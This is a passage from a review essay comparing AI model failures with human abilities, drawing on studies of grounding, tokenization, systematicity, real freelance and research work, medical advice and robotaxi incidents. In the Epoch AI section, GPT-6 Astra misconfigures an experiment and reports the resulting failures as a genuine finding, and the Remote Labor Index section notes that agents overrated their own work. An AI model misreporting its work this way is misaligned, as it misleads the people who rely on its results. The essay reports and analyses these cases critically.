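| Emotion, size, imagery and similar | How exciting or calming is it? | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | How much do people experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | How much do people experience it with the torso? | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Of the four models, only GPT-4 had any matches for senses and movement. This is strong evidence of a gap in the other three, because the standard was rather low. Individual people have their quirks, so a model that gave the average opinion on every word would usually agree with a person more closely than another person would.

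GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on pictures. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini improved most over the text-only models on features that people associate with sight. The strength of that association explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2.

Pictures can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 also matched people on taste, where GPT-3.5 had fallen far short, and taste is almost unrelated to sight in the human ratings. GPT-4 was also more capable in other ways, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of pictures from the other changes.

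Movement was the weakest area overall. Xu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: people seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or such knowledge depends on having a body. More writing about movement could fix the first problem, so only the second is a lack of grounding.

### Colours and sounds from text

An earlier study gave a more favourable picture of what models learn about the senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations were, and the answers correlated with human judgements for every kind of sensation. The models' colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel, in which red blends through purple into blue. GPT-4 did about as well from written descriptions as from direct visual input.

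Xu and colleagues asked how much an experience such as smelling contributes to a concept, which people rarely write down. Marjieh and colleagues instead asked for comparisons within a single sense, and those often have a structure that people have described in detail. They gave the colours as hex codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could partly work out how similar two colours are from the numbers alone.

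Marjieh and colleagues showed that text contains a lot of information about how sensations relate to each other, as conceptual role theory would predict. Qiu (2025) reached a similar conclusion about concepts in general. Models trained only to predict language organised concepts in a way that matched human judgements and closely aligned with human brain activity.

### What people born blind know about appearance

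People blind from birth offer a human comparison. The philosopher John Locke thought they might learn that marigolds are yellow but would never understand colour. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and to rank them by size and height.

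The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because the sighted people found colour easiest to describe. The errors suggested that the blind participants had worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

A second study by Bedny's group, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to name yellow as the colour of a banana. But they understood equally well that two bananas or two stop signs probably have the same colour and that two cars may well differ, and they gave similar explanations. This is nearly the opposite of Locke's view, since blind people knew some of the facts less well but understood colour in much the same way.

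These studies show that someone can have a rich concept of colour without seeing any. They give less support to the idea that a text-only model could have one too, because a blind person can also touch, smell and peel a banana, and ask other people about it. The results also suggest that blind people don't learn as a language model does. A model reads "yellow" next to "banana" thousands of times, so we would expect it to know arbitrary colour facts best.

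### What comes to mind first

Ratings show whether a model can answer a question about an experience, but not whether the experience plays any part when the model uses the word. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this with abstract words. It gave 293 nouns, such as "justice", to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each noun.

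The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words. They checked whether the models used each group for the same nouns as people did. The best model had an average correlation with people of 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

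The people in the original study answered in German, while the models received English translations, which could have lowered the agreement. But a second test, based on a study of emotion words, gave a similar result, with 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. Larger models did not do reliably better.

When the researchers asked models directly how strongly a noun relates to emotion, colour, touch and 11 other qualities, the correlation between the best model's answers and people's rose to about 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better than small ones. In two small Gemma models, the researchers also found internal features that tracked several of these qualities. Strengthening the one for social life raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points.

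Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of this information but don't draw on it as people do when they speak freely. They think more text alone is unlikely to change this. They may be right, but the properties someone lists also depend on habits of answering. Developers train chatbots to be informative, so a chatbot that responds to "justice" with "law" and "fairness" may just be giving the sort of answer users normally want, and a person who mentions anger doesn't necessarily understand justice better.

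### The failures that missing grounding predicts

Searle's argument can't explain any of the models' failures on everyday questions, because the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker. The argument doesn't predict any errors, so no test score could confirm or refute it.

The arguments of Harnad and of Bender and Koller are easier to test. If models fail because they lack contact with the world, they should do worst on questions about how things look, feel and move. Rewording a question shouldn't help much, since words can't replace the missing experience. Pictures should help with questions that involve sight.

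The word ratings fit the first prediction fairly well, at least for the models of 2023, but the everyday choices in *The Model Says Walk* do not. The models in that paper were much better at judging physical limits, such as whether someone can carry a sofa home, than at noticing that something had to be present, even though bodily experience should matter more for the sofa. Missing grounding also doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected its advice about the car wash after a single written question.

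The evidence on whether pictures help is mixed. Pictures may have helped GPT-4 rate words more as people do, but models shown a dog with five legs still tended to answer "four" when asked how many it had. The leading models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested can also process images, but they rarely mentioned feelings.

A lack of grounding may therefore reasonably explain models' weak knowledge of bodily movement, though a shortage of text could have the same effect. Lack of grounding is a poor explanation for most of the everyday mistakes, because in those the models had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it.

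## Letters, rules and symbols

People who blame models' failures on symbols can mean two nearly opposite things. Some say that a model receives only symbols, its tokens, and not the letters inside them. Others say that a model has no true symbols, meaning variables and rules that work the same way whatever values they are given, as x + x = 2x holds for any number. Lack of access to letters would explain little beyond spelling mistakes, but a lack of variables would be far more serious, because a model might then fail at any task with unfamiliar content.

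### The letters in "strawberry"

Large models used to count two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's software splits the word into three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". The numbers assigned to these tokens don't indicate that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two. The model has to learn these counts from text that happens to mention spelling, then add them up.

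A capital letter, or a space or bracket before a word, changes how a tokenizer splits the word. Rabe and colleagues list 16 variants of "strawberry" that use 22 different tokens, so a model has to learn the same spelling many times. Tokenizers also differ between companies. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok.

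A model can get around the problem by spelling the word out in its reasoning. If it writes "s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y", each letter becomes a separate token, and the model can read the running total. If the model can run code, it's even easier to count the letters with a one-line program, which works on the actual characters.

Many models now answer the original question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues found in January 2026 that small variants still tripped up recent models.

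Reasoning doesn't always fix letter-counting errors in smaller models. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open-weight models count the letters in a word. With reasoning off, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token English words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning on, it fell from 100% to 75%. On the hardest task, copying the characters between two given positions in a text of a few hundred words, the best model was right 6.75% of the time.

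Larni and colleagues blame tokenization, but a six-token word is also a long word, and long words take more counting however the software splits them. Their comparison with random strings of the same length is better evidence. Software cuts random strings into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English, so each token hides fewer letters. Only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those, and they should have been harder if unfamiliar text were the problem. Tokenization seems to matter for some models and tasks but not most. *CharBench* (2025) went further and concluded that tokenization plays no significant role in letter tasks and that other properties of the questions matter more.

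The 97.7% for one-token words also shows that a model can answer a question about a word without being given its letters. The input contains none of the letters in a one-token word, so the model must have learned the word's length.

Showing a model the letters isn't enough either, because knowing them and carrying out a procedure on them are separate abilities. Rabe and colleagues added information about spelling to each token's vector in a small model. Its accuracy at counting a given letter rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but it still couldn't reverse a single word, and usually wrote the word forwards.

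Language models have trouble counting even when tokenization doesn't obscure the items. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical, separated items, such as a's with commas between them, and asked how many items there were. Every model for which they could establish a limit counted almost perfectly up to that length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 started failing at 317.

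Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without reasoning, and the median gain from reasoning was zero. They suggest that a written note helps only if the model can find its place again, which is easy in "strawberry" but hard among hundreds of identical a's. A person counting with a pencil can cross off each item. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy such a string, and both made mistakes after a few hundred items, so numbering the items as they copied might not have helped either.

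### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The complaint about variables and rules is much older than language models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who had answered Searle, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property of thought *systematicity*.

They proposed that the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts. If it represents "John loves Mary" as loves(John, Mary), it already has everything it needs for loves(Mary, John). A neural network might instead represent each sentence as a single pattern without separate parts. It could learn both sentences through training, but its design would not guarantee that a network able to represent one could also represent the other.

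Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why minds are always systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, emphasise that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not claim a network could never behave systematically. Suppose a language has only four sentences. A speaker could store them as a list and use all four perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four.

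*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. Someone could write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas agree, but answer that writing such a program would take special effort, whereas a symbolic system is systematic by default. This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim from what networks lack to what they tend to learn, which experiments can test.

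### Made-up commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks to translate commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. These were recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models. When the researchers held back a random fifth of the 20,910 possible commands from training, the best network translated 99.8% of the held-back commands correctly.

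A person who learns that "to dax" is a new action immediately understands "dax twice". In another round of training, the networks saw "jump" only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of combination. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" combinations right. After 32 different examples of such combinations, it reached 88.4%. It could learn them, but it seemed to need many examples, whereas a rule that applies to any verb would need none.

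Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that a small transformer had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a different kind of training. They trained it on 100,000 sets of examples from invented languages. The same words kept changing their meaning, so memorising them was useless. In one language "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. The network had to work out such meanings from a few examples and apply them to a word it had seen only in isolation.

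Twenty-five people got 80.7% of the test questions right. The network got 82.4% when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and its best version got 100% when it always gave its most likely answer. With similar training, a network had an error rate of only 0.22% on the "jump" test, but it failed every command that required more actions than it had practised.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that its developers had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the language and the examples but asked 100 new questions, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network always answered 51 correctly, always got 25 wrong and was inconsistent on the other 24. On one question, it was right 62% of the time when the new word meant green and 16% when the word meant yellow. It could learn a word for repeating something between two and eight times,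 the range it was trained on, but not a word for repeating something once or nine times.

The new questions weren't tested on people, but it is hard to believe that someone who had just learned "eight times" would be stumped by "nine times". The results are good evidence that this network had not learned a general rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas also conclude that today's general-purpose networks don't behave systematically, but their results don't support this. They tested only Lake and Baroni's network, which has 1.4 million weights, and several others that they trained by the same method. Leading models are far larger and have been trained on a far greater variety of rules.

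### Common answers and rare ones

A rule for decoding a cipher should work equally well on any message. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, because the models are trained mainly to predict text. They tested this prediction on simple tasks with exactly one right answer.

| Task | Model | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
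| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding a cipher | GPT-4 (2023) | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 (2023) | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a cipher | o1-preview (2024) | 92% | 47% |

GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13, which is common online, but turned the same sentence with a shift of 12 into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but went wrong multiplying it by 7/5 and adding 31. It counted 30 letters correctly, but also gave 30 as the count for 29 letters.

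These errors resemble the ones about five-legged dogs, where models also defaulted to the likely answer. People do this too. Song and colleagues list difficulty with abstract or unfamiliar content as a bias that models share with people.

The last row of the table comes from *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason. On the original tests, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly vanished. For example, o1-preview made acronyms correctly 100% of the time from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time from the second letters. The gap reappeared when the researchers made a task harder, for instance by having the model sort words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order. The model still did much worse when the correct answer was an unlikely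 one.

GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in October 2024, applied the same idea to school arithmetic. They turned 100 word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The originals had been public since 2021, so part of the drop may come from models having seen them in training. The drop was also very small for the strongest models, with GPT-4o scoring about 95% on both sets.

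Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more, by up to 65%. For example, when a problem about how many kiwis someone had picked mentioned that five were smaller than average, models often subtracted five. This is a weakness, but it doesn't clearly show that the models lack variables, because they did the arithmetic correctly but used an irrelevant fact. Some pupils might make the same mistake, since exam questions seldom include such facts.

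In 2025 leading models applied rules much more reliably. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) reports that, without special instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.7% of about 300 logic questions right, o3 96.7% and DeepSeek R1 94.3%. In 2026 the best models solved more than 95% of the harder ARC grid puzzles, each of which has its own rule. McCoy and colleagues used different tests, so these results don't show whether unlikely answers are still harder for today's models.

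### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 another group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

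2ⁿ − 1 moves,

which is 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Models did well with few discs, but their accuracy had collapsed by about ten. They also wrote less reasoning text as they approached that point, although they had room for more. Giving them the method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models could not reliably carry out an exact procedure.

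Alex Lawsen replied within days that much of the collapse came from the test. The models had to list every move, and fifteen discs would need more than 160,000 tokens even at five tokens a move. Some of the models could write only 64,000. In another puzzle, models had to ferry pairs of people across a river. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, models did well.

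Both of Lawsen's objections are sound and rule out the largest puzzles as evidence, but they don't account for all the failures. A ten-disc puzzle needs only about 5,000 tokens by the same estimate, and one model that solved a five-disc puzzle failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could have recalled the answer.

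A model can know the rule and still fail at ten discs. If it made each move correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete all 1,023 moves only 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36). Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and the Apple researchers had no human baseline. Models that work without code evidently do struggle with long, exact procedures, as Dai and Fan's counting test also suggests.

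### Adding explicit symbols

Some researchers have long argued that AI needs both neural networks, which are flexible, and explicit symbolic programs, which are exact. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested how well a symbolic system could do without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, tries to solve the ARC grid puzzles by searching for a short program that turns each example's first grid into its second. It varies and recombines candidate programs, and prefers those that are both simple and accurate. A program that listed the colour of every cell would fit the examples, but it would be long and useless on a new grid.

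AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this with the three best entries in the 2025 contest, which scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% according to ARC Prize. But the contest used private puzzles, while AlexNot's makers could study the public ones. When they combined AlexNot with the winning neural system, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with the winner's 24.0%. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so we can't credit the whole difference to AlexNot.

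These results make a good case for symbolic programs, because AlexNot needs few resources and a person can read the rule it found. But the best language models now do well on the puzzles too, so the results don't show that a network needs such a program to solve them. Case and Danger themselves don't want to return to purely symbolic AI.

Language models can also write the symbolic part themselves. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that letting models write and run code raised GPT-5.2's score on the public puzzles by 10 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20. Symbolica was promoting its own software, but the gains are consistent with those from using code on BabyVision's visual puzzles.

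Machine-checked proofs are the strongest evidence against the claim that networks can't use variables. When a theorem is about every whole number, Lean rejects any step that works only for familiar cases. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis Alpöge found with Claude passed this check. A system that could apply rules only to familiar content would have almost no chance of producing that proof.

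The proofs also support the case for hybrid systems, because Lean is a symbolic program. It rejects failed attempts, so a finished proof doesn't show how often the model broke a rule along the way. The evidence for giving networks such tools is strong, but there is much less evidence for building symbolic machinery into the networks themselves. Neither the proofs nor the tools explain why minds are systematic, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, because a network that uses variables well might have learned to do so even though its design didn't guarantee it.

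Explicit symbols would help little with the car wash question. A planning program would recommend driving every time if its input included the fact that the car had to be at the car wash. But the models that recommended walking had mostly left that fact out, and a program can't use a fact it hasn't been given. The frame problem, after all, first arose in formal logic rather than in neural networks.

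## Failures in real work and use

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI does work that people pay for. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects include 3D product models, floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and small games. Each comes with the brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

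An agent, a model that can operate a computer by itself, receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, equivalent to 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

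Some of the increase up to mid-2026 probably came from a better harness rather than better models. The testers gave the newer agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the first one's work.

A low score on this index doesn't necessarily show a gap between people and models, since most people couldn't design a ring in 3D software either. The freelancers presumably gave the researchers work they were proud of, and nobody has measured how often a second professional would match it. The faults that anyone could see without professional skill are more relevant.

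### Faults that a client would notice

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. Some pieces of work had more than one kind of fault.

| Fault | Share of the agents' work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
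| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

A model that can write a video-editing program surely knows that eight seconds is shorter than eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues think many of the failures happened because agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when that meant watching, listening or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety later found that agents overrated their work and rarely examined it critically. Results improved when a second agent opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the brief.

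The newer agents' faults were often harder to spot. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator, and its 3D model was a misshapen block without textures. In another project, Fable 5 designed a ring that looked good until the evaluators examined the prongs holding the stone, which were crudely rounded. None of the three Fable 5 projects that the Center for AI Safety chose to display would have been acceptable as finished work.

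An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety missed many of these faults. It opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers had adjusted it until it agreed with people overall on earlier models' work. But it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

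The human judgements may also be less reliable than they look. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work in 2025 was unacceptable, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of it would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). The researchers rechecked every success, so the scores probably include few wrongly accepted projects, but this wouldn't have caught good work that evaluators had rejected.

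Projects that took people longer were not harder for the agents. The agents could finish some digital art and programming work in minutes when a person would need hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a game as it was being played, which a skilled person can do quickly. A client therefore can't predict whether an agent will manage a job from how long it would take a person.

Failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget of $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ its success rate of 0.158), compared with the $633 that professionals charged on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $363 per acceptable result, not counting the time someone would spend sorting the good results from the bad.

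### Research and design work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for changes.

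In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read.

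Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but it means that the scores understate how much of the staff's work models can do. A follow-up test included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of its six models met the standard for employees, according to Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

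A perfect score on such tests wouldn't mean a model could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index also leaves out work that involves teamwork or talking with the client, so it can't show what happens when a person doesn't know which facts the model needs.

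### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

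The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

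The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants were assigned at random, so differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain this result.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. People often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message contained only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 65% to 73% of all conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full description. More was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers, fewer than 35% of which included a relevant condition. The models often suggested several possibilities, and people had to decide which to believe.

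The models aren't to blame for all of this, since participants who ignored correct suggestions also made mistakes. But a good doctor doesn't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, and asks about the ones they haven't mentioned. A model that can identify which symptom would change its advice but doesn't ask about it has failed in much the same way as a model that overlooks a hidden constraint.

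The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully. The three models date from 2024, so the trial doesn't show how well people do with current ones. Still, a model's score alone can be a poor guide to how much it helps. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people.

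### What people expect a model to know

People also have to decide which tasks to give a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that decision. They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task.

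For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, did not affect their estimates for arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

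Difficulty also seemed to matter. Seeing a model get an easy question right did little to raise people's confidence that it could answer hard ones, but seeing it get an easy one wrong lowered that confidence. This makes sense if people judge models as they judge each other. Someone who can do university physics can nearly always do school arithmetic, because they had to learn the arithmetic first. A language model didn't have to learn things in that order, so its success on a hard question is weaker evidence that it can answer easy ones.

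In one of the study's examples, people saw a correct answer to an economics question and became more confident that the model could do a simple calculation with small whole numbers. Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the calculation wrong. The researchers picked such examples to illustrate the problem and didn't measure how often success on a hard task misleads people about an easy one.

A version of their argument with numbers shows how this kind of mistake can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. A second model can do both arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. Its user sees it solve an advanced problem and so gives it equal amounts of all three. Only two thirds of its answers are right, although it can do everything the first model can.

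Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by scoring people's expectations:

score = y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is how likely people think the model is to be right, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The score is higher when people trust right answers and doubt wrong ones. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

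With α = 1, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best of the eight models, with a score of 0.569. With α = 99, which represents someone who will use a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 came last. The researchers concluded that large models can inspire false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion is plausible, but this test supports it only weakly. At α = 99, the best model scored 0.392 and GPT-4 scored 0.379. With 500 sampled pairs of questions, that difference could be due to chance. The study also used the small model to predict what people would expect, and nobody in the study had to decide whether to rely on a model. People may have become better judges since 2024, now that many use chatbots every day.

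### Driving incidents and the limits of field evidence

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and another had tried to pass a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

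Most drivers would understand that a row of police cars across the road means they should wait. Yet Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. According to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). Waymo also told Fortune that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

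These facts don't contradict each other. A car can be better than people at the things that prevent most crashes, such as staying alert and watching the road, and still misread an unusual scene. We also can't judge how the cars behave at roadworks from an average over 270 million miles, because they spend only a small part of their time there.

We can learn little from these incidents about why a chatbot would miss a hidden constraint, because a driving system is not a chat model. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and laser sensors that the company developed for driving. Their constant contact with the physical world, which chatbots are often said to lack, evidently didn't prevent the mistakes.

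It's also hard to tell from the outside what went wrong. A self-driving car might enter a road closure because its sensors missed the cones, its map was out of date, or it detected the cones but planned a bad route around them. Likewise, in office work, a poor result may come from the model, the harness, vague instructions or a missing file.

The number of incidents means little without knowing how many times something could have gone wrong. If Waymo's cars had encountered 20 closures, driving into ten of them would be alarming, but if they had encountered 20,000, that rate might be better than human drivers'. People drive into roadworks too, and the company's crash statistics don't show how often people do.

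Selective reporting can make AI systems seem more or less reliable than they are. A video of a robotaxi trying to get past the police spreads widely, but people rarely post one of a robotaxi waiting its turn. Companies have an incentive to publicise successes and tend to do so. Some failures are never counted because nobody notices them. A client who looked only at GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, and never opened the 3D file, would have recorded that project as a success.

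## How to measure a gap fairly

Babies and animals can't explain their mistakes, and neither can a robotaxi. To find the cause of a baby's or an animal's mistake, psychologists look for an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, remove it and test again. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that AI researchers should do the same.

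Babies have poor control of their hands, so dropping their toys doesn't show that they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists instead showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies looked longer at the floating object, so they evidently expected things to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak would have been.

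### Obstacles that only one side faces

People and machines often face different obstacles in a test that looks the same for both. Changes too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network label a photo of a cat "dog". But human eyes blur fine detail before the brain receives it. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them began to look doglike to people too. People who saw the altered picture briefly also tended to answer "dog".

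Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that the pattern looks like nothing in particular. When people had to choose from such labels in a study by Firestone and a colleague, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

One difference remained after this kind of scrutiny. Nine image-recognition networks tested in 2018 were at or near chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one problem of this type, people needed six examples, but the best network was still no better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and blurred vision would only have made the task harder for people. Firestone therefore considers this a real difference in ability, though only for networks of that design.

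Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They argue that researchers are quick to doubt a model's successes but seldom ask whether something irrelevant caused a failure. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the task. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people.

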